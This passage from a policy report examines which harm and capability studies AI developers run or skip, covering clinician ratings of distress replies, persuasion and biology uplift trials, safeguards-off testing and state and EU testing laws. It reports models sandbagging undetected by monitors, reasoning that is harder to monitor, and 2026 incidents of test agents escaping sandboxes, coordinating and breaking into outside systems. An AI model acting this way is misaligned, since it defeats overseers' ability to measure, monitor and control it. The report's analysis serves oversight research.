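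OpenAI also measured how well its models responded to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the models' replies. Experts found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of conversation. The experts' ratings agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which suggests that these judgements are hard. In an automated test on difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5 to 92 per cent for the updated one. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, and said in a technical addendum that the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations.

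These results concern the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI did not report what happened to the people who received them. A clinician may approve of a reply that suggests calling a friend, but the user may ignore the suggestion and keep chatting. Outsiders would also struggle to check the estimates, because OpenAI wrote the definitions, selected the clinicians and holds the conversations. OpenAI says it may revise its methods, so later figures may not be comparable with these.

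Still, OpenAI published the estimates, and Windows Central's writer knew of no AI company of its size that had released such data before. The article's headline called the figures a "staggering mental health crisis". A rival that had never made such estimates would have had no figures to report, so its executives could conclude from this coverage, as from Meta's leak, that studying harm invites bad press.

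### Consent and the studies still missing

OpenAI's researchers gave reasons for not experimenting on ordinary users. Phang and colleagues believe that people should know about and agree to any experiment concerning their emotional well-being, especially one meant to detect psychological harm. Automated analysis protects privacy but limits what researchers can learn, and the company doesn't collect many of the personal details researchers would need. A trial with volunteers avoids some of these problems, but it is expensive and involves fewer people, who may not behave as they normally would.

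These are good reasons to ask for consent, but OpenAI was already experimenting on ordinary users through A/B tests. In April 2025 it gave some of them a more sycophantic model and measured whether they liked it. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention asking for their agreement, and it describes testing with volunteers as an addition to the process. Asking people about their loneliness is more intrusive than counting their clicks, so a stricter rule for well-being research makes sense. But the model poses the same risk to users whichever outcome the company measures. If a company needs consent only when it looks for harm, studying harm will be harder than studying what users like.

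This published work lacked several kinds of study. The trial lasted only four weeks and had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Its participants were almost 40 on average, so it offers little guidance about teenagers. Yet lawsuits accuse the chatbot company Character.AI of encouraging self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to its bots. Studying minors is harder because researchers normally need a parent's permission, and a teenager may not want a parent to know about the conversations.

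The companies' research also left out some users. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to analyse conversations with its Claude models while protecting privacy. As of early 2025, according to Strauss and colleagues, it covered only people who used Anthropic's own app, not those who reached Claude through another company's software. OpenAI's study of emotional use analysed only conversations in English.

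The most serious gap is the lack of data linking people's use of a chatbot to what later happens to them. With users' consent, a developer could randomly give some of them a more reserved version for a year and compare the two groups' medical records. Suppose one person in 1,000 would have a psychotic or manic episode during the year on the reserved version, and the ordinary version doubled that rate. The trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The total of 47,000 is far more than most universities could recruit, but only about one in 17,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025.

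Volunteers might be healthier than other users. The researchers would also have to watch for early signs of harm and be ready to stop the study. An independent team should hold the medical records, since few people would want a chatbot company to have them. The C8 Science Panel, which DuPont funded but did not control, is a possible model.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Chatbots may also affect their users' jobs, and the main allegation is that OpenAI held back research on this subject. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left the company in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing WIRED, he described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left.

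Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays WIRED's claim that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. Aaron Chatterji, who led the research team, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who is known for political damage control. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

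Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and said that the limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He explained that the company was so prominent, and so many people reviewed its work from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, and its economists moved under the company's new chief economist.

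If the economists had finished studies of job losses that OpenAI would not release, those results belong on the fifth step of the scale, which covers findings that a company withholds. If they stopped proposing such studies because they expected a refusal, the research counts as undone science. The press accounts mostly describe withheld findings, but withholding can lead to undone science, since a researcher who can't publish on a subject has less reason to study it.

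A company can have good reasons to hold back a forecast of job losses. Such forecasts are uncertain, and a poorly supported one from OpenAI could alarm people and influence policy. The same caution should apply to favourable estimates, such as the finding OpenAI's team published under Chatterji that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

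## Capability and misuse studies that AI developers do and do not run

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each have a written policy on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The policy sets levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards, and in some places the law now requires something similar. The companies therefore test new models for the listed abilities and describe the tests in system cards. They have less reason to test an ability that their policy leaves out.

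### What four developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared in the same week and are among the most detailed recent documents. The table also draws on xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, an older model.

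| Type of study | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift trials with people | Partly done: relies on earlier trials | Done: Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cyber tests | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Persuasion tests | Declined: not a tracked risk since 2025 | Partly done: simulated targets | Done | Done |
| Tests with safeguards off and on | Done | Done | Not reported | Partly done |
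| Worst-case tests of modified open-weight models | Done: 2025 | Does not apply | Not reported | Not reported |
| Measured rates of real misuse | Partly done: individual cases | Partly done: individual cases | Partly done: individual cases | Not reported |

"Done" means that the company has described such a test, whatever its quality. "Declined" means that the company publicly chose not to track the risk. "Not reported" means that no public account of the study turned up, so the company may have done it without disclosing it.

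An uplift study measures how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than with other tools. Anthropic lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" among its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. For Astra, OpenAI relied on four sets of laboratory questions, outside testers, and its earlier wet-lab uplift studies, in which people carry out real experiments.

All four companies test how well their models can hack, probably because a computer can mark the results and nobody has to recruit volunteers. An attack on a test system either works or fails. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

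Open-weight models need a different test because anyone can download and alter them, and the developer can't recall them. A company that tests only the version it releases learns little about how dangerous a hostile user could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made the company's gpt-oss models more dangerous before release and then tested them. Even the altered models scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had not rated as high risk in biology or hacking. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so the test doesn't apply to it.

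### Harms in the news and risks on model cards

The table covers large companies, but thousands of smaller developers also release models. They usually include a model card, a short document on what the model is for and where it fails. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 of them (14 per cent) had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled in the details the template asks for.

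The 9,668 model cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract these mentions and sort them into seven categories. They used the same method to sort 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteer editors compile from media reports. Malicious use made up more than 22 per cent of the incidents but only 4 per cent of the risks on model cards. Most of the malicious-use incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In published risk frameworks, 17 per cent of the risks were in this category.

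The gap is real but hard to interpret, because the percentages are shares of different things. One developer's card warns that a video model "outputs realistic faces", a single mention that could cover hundreds of deepfake scams. Journalists also find a scam more newsworthy than an ordinary wrong answer, so the database probably overstates the malicious share of harm from AI. Finally, 96 per cent of the risk sections were exact copies of others, and Rao and colleagues included the copies in this comparison, so a few popular cards had a large influence on the 4 per cent figure.

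GPT-4o was about 83 per cent accurate when it sorted risks that people had already classified, and its most common error was to put too many under malicious use. This could have inflated the figures for both incidents and cards. The catalogue leaves out documents that companies publish elsewhere, so the 4 per cent figure does not cover OpenAI's or Anthropic's system cards.

On the six-step scale, most of these cards belong at the first step, where the only evidence is silence. Many of the people who wrote them had probably adapted somebody else's model and had neither the money nor the skill to study misuse. Rao and colleagues add that misuse depends on human behaviour, which is hard to predict. Both explanations are better excuses for a hobbyist than for the company that built the original model. Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap in companies' published research on misinformation.

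### Why test with the safeguards off and on

A chatbot may fail to help a would-be poisoner because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards make it refuse. If someone gets round the safeguards, only the lack of knowledge protects the public. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that companies should test each model before adding safeguards, to learn how bad a failure of the safeguards would be, and again afterwards, to learn how likely a failure is.

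They tried this on four models. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. If the models were as accurate on the requests as on the questions, GPT-4o would have given correct help about 35 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.7) and o1 at most 11 per cent (0.15 × 0.75). With no safeguards, both would have given correct help at least 70 per cent of the time.

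Bowen and colleagues describe this as a demonstration and admit that their risk thresholds were arbitrary. They also had no access to versions without safeguards, which only the developers could supply.

In July 2025, most companies were criticized for reporting only one of two kinds of test, those with safeguards or those without. OpenAI and Anthropic now report both. Anthropic releases one model under two names, Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones for vetted users. It also tests a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit, a helpful-only version of Astra and two versions with safeguards.

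A model's refusals can badly distort a test of its ability. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, well below the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But Astra declined to fully answer about 16 of them. If all of those are counted as correct, its score is 90 per cent. Its true ability is somewhere between these figures, and a company that reported only the lower one could truthfully say that the model scored below the warning level.

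Testing only for ability can be just as misleading. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, for example to radicalise someone. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, with no need for tricks to get round its safeguards. Google was already testing how manipulative that model could be, but measuring its skill would not have shown how readily it would comply with such requests.

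### How hard the testers try

Even with its safeguards off, a model may do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. Critics of safety testing object that weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI accepts this point about its own tests and calls the results a lower bound on what Astra might do with more elicitation.

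OpenAI's experts left Astra to look for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser without hints. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The version it broke turned out to lack some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break the official release.

Results also depend on how testers count successes. On a set of ten long hacking tasks, Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average, but solved nine of the ten tasks at least once. The average is the better measure of reliability, but the number of tasks solved at least once matters more if an attacker can keep trying without being caught.

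Weak elicitation resembles the third step of the scale, a study designed to be unlikely to find harm. It doesn't prove that a company meant to avoid finding harm, because every test has to end at some point, and more time and computing power cost money. But a company that reports a low score should say how long it tried to elicit the capability, as a drug company should say how long its trial lasted.

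Tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. Astra got full marks on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the model could have learned about the security flaws in training. A model could also underperform on purpose, and Astra was able to do this without OpenAI's monitors noticing when instructed to. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing so unprompted in its tests of dangerous abilities, but the result makes a poor score less reassuring.

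### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Most tests of biological risk ask the model questions. They can't show whether a beginner could follow its answers in a laboratory, where much depends on skills that are hard to put into words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

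The trial ran for eight weeks from June 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who marked the work did not know which participants had used AI.

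The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was well within what chance would produce.

Too few people in either group succeeded for this result to rule out an effect of AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw, doubling the odds of success would have raised it from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting that increase. An 80 per cent chance would have required roughly 300 to 400 people in each group.

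The other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI moderately hindered people, to 2.6.

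The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

This may be partly because participants didn't get the most out of the AI. Four in ten of those who had access to it never uploaded a picture for it to examine. But those who used it more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone was not enough.

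Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst case. Participants had an easier task than a real attempt because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they also had only eight weeks and no specialised AI tools. The larger problem is the models' age. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out partway through the trial and were more than a year old by October 2026. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. A reassuring result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about Astra or Mythos 5.1.

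The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, helped fund the research and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, so nobody could later choose a more convenient one.

### Persuasion and the decision to stop tracking it

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities it must test for and guard against. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the list to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for the models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse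 such as covert influence operations.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British political issues. The researchers worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the University of Oxford. In the three experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

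The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. AI also beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional fundraisers by 5.9.

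The researchers then tried to close the gap by showing 43 of the debaters the AI's instructions and what it would have said in their own past conversations. Their results improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. In a typical conversation it made about 37 checkable claims, but only about 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as strongly associated with changed minds as true ones, and people could hardly tell when the other side was making things up.

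In the last experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the fundraisers raised 6.6p more per person and the AI raised 21.3p more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating, made about four and a half months after the first.

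This gives OpenAI's decision some support, since an opinion that mostly reverts within a year can probably be remedied. But a temporary change of opinion can still affect how someone votes on election day, or last long enough for a fraudster to take a victim's money. The participants were also paid to talk with a stranger, typically for 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention. The study shows that AI can be more persuasive than experts under good conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

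OpenAI's alternative measures also have a gap. Rules can stop a model from arguing for terrorism, and Kowal and colleagues' results suggest that OpenAI's models follow them. But a model will usually help persuade someone to donate to charity or support a housing policy, because doing so is legitimate. Only a test of persuasive ability can measure how much more persuasive that help has become.

Other companies did the opposite. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of critical abilities five months after OpenAI's decision, and Google DeepMind (2026) reported using its research on the subject to test Gemini 3 Pro. xAI also assesses manipulation. Anthropic ran a test in which Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards removed, conducted an influence campaign. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but the company judged the result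 inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

OpenAI's decision was not a refusal to run a particular study, and the company may still research persuasion. The decision did not stop others from studying it either. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI without needing any of the companies' user records. If blame depends on whether only OpenAI has the access a study requires, the company bears less blame for a missing persuasion study than for a missing study of how its own users behave.

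### Who searched the logs after the 2026 incidents

Some studies only require someone to read existing records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

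METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour as an outside investigator. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The dates suggest that Anthropic searched its old records after learning from OpenAI's case what to look for. It may have been investigating already, but it announced three breaches from several months together, which looks more like the result of a search than of routine monitoring.

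An unread log is hard to place on the six-step scale because the data exist, as in suppression, but nobody has drawn a result from them, as in undone science. Before July, a developer could perhaps say that it had no warning that agents were leaving their test environments. After that, every developer running similar tests had been warned, had exclusive access to its own records, and could search them at little expense. A company that has announced nothing since may have searched and found nothing, or may never have looked. It could show which is true by publishing which months of tests it searched and how.

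As a result, OpenAI says it now monitors everything its Astra agents do internally, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff who can stop them. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

### Why some studies are missing

Cost explains the shortage of laboratory trials better than it explains the other gaps. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory (153 people, 37 sessions on average, four hours each), and a trial with enough people to detect a doubling of the odds would have needed several times as many hours. A large developer could afford such a trial, but it would be a serious expense. Persuasion studies cost much less per person, since most participants need only spend a quarter of an hour at a computer.

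The time a trial takes is a stronger reason not to run one. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and two of the companies had released new models while the trial was still running. A developer that waited for such a trial before every release would fall behind its competitors. It could still run one after release, or test every second or third model, and the results would be somewhat out of date but more informative than none.

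Some findings are dangerous to publish. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra had broken into because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws, and it shares its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outsiders. Such danger is a good reason to leave details out of a system card, but not to skip the research. Because developers withhold some findings, readers can't assume that an unreported study wasn't done, especially in biology.

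Companies also lack good methods for studying the most extreme risks. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes its estimates of the harm from biological, chemical and similar attacks as highly uncertain because there is so little historical evidence. OpenAI says it is hard to decide what score on its newest biology tests should count as dangerous, and it is retiring two older tests partly because they are flawed. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure persuasion in real people.

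The least charitable explanation is that companies avoid tests that might show a model has crossed one of their own thresholds, which would require them to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. They can also change the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, accuses Anthropic of doing this with its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold was originally whether a model could significantly help people trying to make such weapons. It is now whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts, which is harder to meet. Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in its system card.

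Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not cross the threshold, but added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older wording, that capability might have been enough to cross the threshold, though readers can make this criticism only because Anthropic published the statement.

Developers have published a good deal that reflects badly on their models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level for hacking. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, and it confirmed in September that Astra had crossed the threshold. It could have argued that Astra was still below the threshold by citing Irregular's tests, in which Astra never succeeded against a fully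 hardened target.

These admissions do less commercial damage than a drug company's admission that its pill causes heart attacks. A model that is dangerously good at hacking is also good at finding flaws for customers to fix, so announcing the danger also advertises the model. Findings that give customers no reason to pay more are better evidence of candour. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

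A cautious rule can even give a company a reason to test. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" risk in biology, meaning that it might help a novice create a known threat, although OpenAI has not proved that it would. The company says further wet-lab studies may change this conclusion. Because the model is already rated "High", a trial can't raise it to that level, but a reassuring result could let OpenAI relax its safeguards. The European rule of "no data, no market" gives chemical companies a similar incentive.

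None of these explanations accounts well for the lack of figures on how often people misuse the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish accounts of individual abusers they have caught, but these cases don't show whether misuse is growing or which safeguards reduce it. Firms could estimate the rate of misuse much as OpenAI estimated how many of its users are in distress. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attempt at fraud, a random sample of ten million would contain about 100 attempts. If a classifier caught 80 of them and wrongly flagged 100 innocent conversations, staff would have only 180 to check. This method would miss abusers who disguise their purpose, and users might object to anyone reading their conversations. But measuring an approximate rate the same way each year would cost far less than a laboratory trial, and the results would reveal nothing useful to a criminal.

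## Laws that require AI developers to look, and laws that penalise knowing

The law partly determines whether an AI developer searches its old test logs or measures how often people misuse its models. A reporting duty obliges a company to pass on what it knows, such as an accident or a bad test result, while a duty to test obliges it to investigate whether or not it suspects a problem. DuPont faced only a reporting duty, so EPA could penalise it for withholding its workers' blood results but not for leaving the pregnancy study unfinished.

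A reporting duty on its own can give developers a reason not to look. Suppose a developer has a year of unread logs from tests of its AI agents. If its staff search them and find that an agent broke into another firm's computers, the developer may have to report the break-in and face an investigation. If nobody searches, it has nothing to report and has broken no rule. The incentive not to look is weaker if somebody else is likely to notice, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. It is strongest for harms that outsiders can't trace to the company, such as a gradual worsening of some users' mental health.

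### Who chooses the tests under four laws

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of the largest models since August 2025. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its main duties for large developers start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

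The three state acts share much of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and impose their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the results | What happens if the developer does not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, within requirements set by the Act and the code | The EU's AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
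| California SB 53 | The developer | The public and the state, in summary | A penalty of up to $1 million, if the developer's own policy promised the test |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The public and the state, in summary | The same, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The public and the state, in summary; an auditor, in full | The same as New York, and from 2028 an auditor may report the gap |

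The EU's AI Act comes closest to a duty to test. It requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Developers must also document their evaluation methods. They can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice or by other adequate means.

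The code, published in July 2025, limits a developer's freedom to stop studying a subject. Every signatory must assess a list of risks that includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed it three months after removing persuasion from the risks it tracked under its own policy. But signatories still design and run most of the tests themselves, much as chemical companies do under REACH.

The state acts require a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a policy that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it uses outside assessors. The acts do not prescribe any tests. A framework with no assessments would probably not comply, but the company decides which assessments to include, so the acts require it to run a particular test only if its framework promises that test.

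This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague. A company that promises ten studies and runs nine has broken the law, even though it has run more studies than a company that promised five and ran them all. Publicity discourages weak promises, because customers and critics can compare frameworks. A company that makes a material change must also publish its reasons within 30 days, though it does not need anyone's approval.

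The state penalties are also small. If a company promised a laboratory trial costing $5 million and skipped it, the maximum fines for a first violation in all three states would total $3 million. The European maximum for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million.

Legislators have tried to go further. Kierans and colleagues recount that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to assess their systems for catastrophic risks, but the governor vetoed it. New York Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the first version of the RAISE Act would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the final text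 reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. Hochul's complaint had some merit, since a company can't tell when it has satisfied a general duty to look for danger. But a legislature can make the duty more specific, for example by listing the risks to assess, as the European code does.

Federal policy could also displace these laws. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

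### Harms that the state acts leave out

The state acts cover only "catastrophic risk", which means a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that worsened psychosis in thousands of users would not qualify, because each case would be a separate incident. A model that helped fraudsters steal $500 from each of a million people would not qualify either.

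These acts therefore do not cover the missing studies of loneliness, dependence and everyday misuse. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, would also cover large chatbot providers and require them to publish a child protection plan. A plan could commit a provider to studying how its chatbot affects children, though companies might again promise as little as possible.

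### When the reporting clock starts

All three states also require developers to report incidents, and the wording of each rule affects how much a company gains from ignorance. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after "discovering" it, so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation was complete. Illinois gives them 72 hours from learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York has a similar rule. In those two states, a manager can't delay the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. But the 72 hours still start only when somebody learns the facts, so evidence in a log that nobody has read doesn't trigger the duty to report.

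The definition of an incident is narrow too. It covers stolen model weights or loss of control of a model if somebody is hurt, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under this definition only if the agents had deceived the company in that way, which would take a close reading of the logs to establish.

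Large developers must also send each state regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement does not by itself oblige them to assess that risk. Their frameworks must describe how they assess it, so they can't ignore it entirely, but they can decide how often and how thoroughly to look.

All three acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that has not tested for a danger can say in good faith that it knows of none. A court might still find it unreasonable to reassure the public about something nobody has examined. A developer that says nothing on the subject would avoid this problem.

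### What an Illinois auditor could find

From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Illinois requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

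The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published reports, and required them to assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. The state also receives a redacted copy.

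Such an auditor could discover that a company promised a biological uplift study and never ran it, or that a published summary left out the worst result. These findings would be useful and hard for any outsider to obtain without an audit. But the audit measures compliance with the act and so, in large part, with the company's own framework. If the framework doesn't mention persuasion, an auditor can report full compliance even if no one has tested it. The auditor may recommend improvements only if the company has materially deviated from the requirements, and the company does not have to accept them.

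The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. DuPont and its opponents avoided this problem by choosing the C8 Science Panel jointly. A state could do something similar by assigning auditors itself and charging the developers.

### Letting outsiders choose the study

Some proposals would let outsiders decide what to investigate. A legal safe harbour, for example, would protect researchers from being sued or losing their accounts for testing a product in good faith. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but researchers may need to make such attempts to find out how well the safeguards work. A safe harbour would place little burden on developers, and it would suit studies that need only ordinary access to a model, such as tests of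 how readily the model helps with scams.

None of the three state acts contains a safe harbour, but the Illinois act removes one small obstacle. Giving outsiders a model mainly for research, development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company can do this before publishing a transparency report. The California and New York acts exempt development and evaluation but do not mention research.

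A safe harbour would not let researchers find out how often people misuse a model or what happens to its heaviest users, because that information is in the developer's records. The state acts do not give researchers access to those records either. California's act also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the state funds it. Academics could use it to run experiments on models whose weights are public, but it would not give them access to anyone's conversations with ChatGPT. The EU's Digital Services Act is a possible template, because it lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks.

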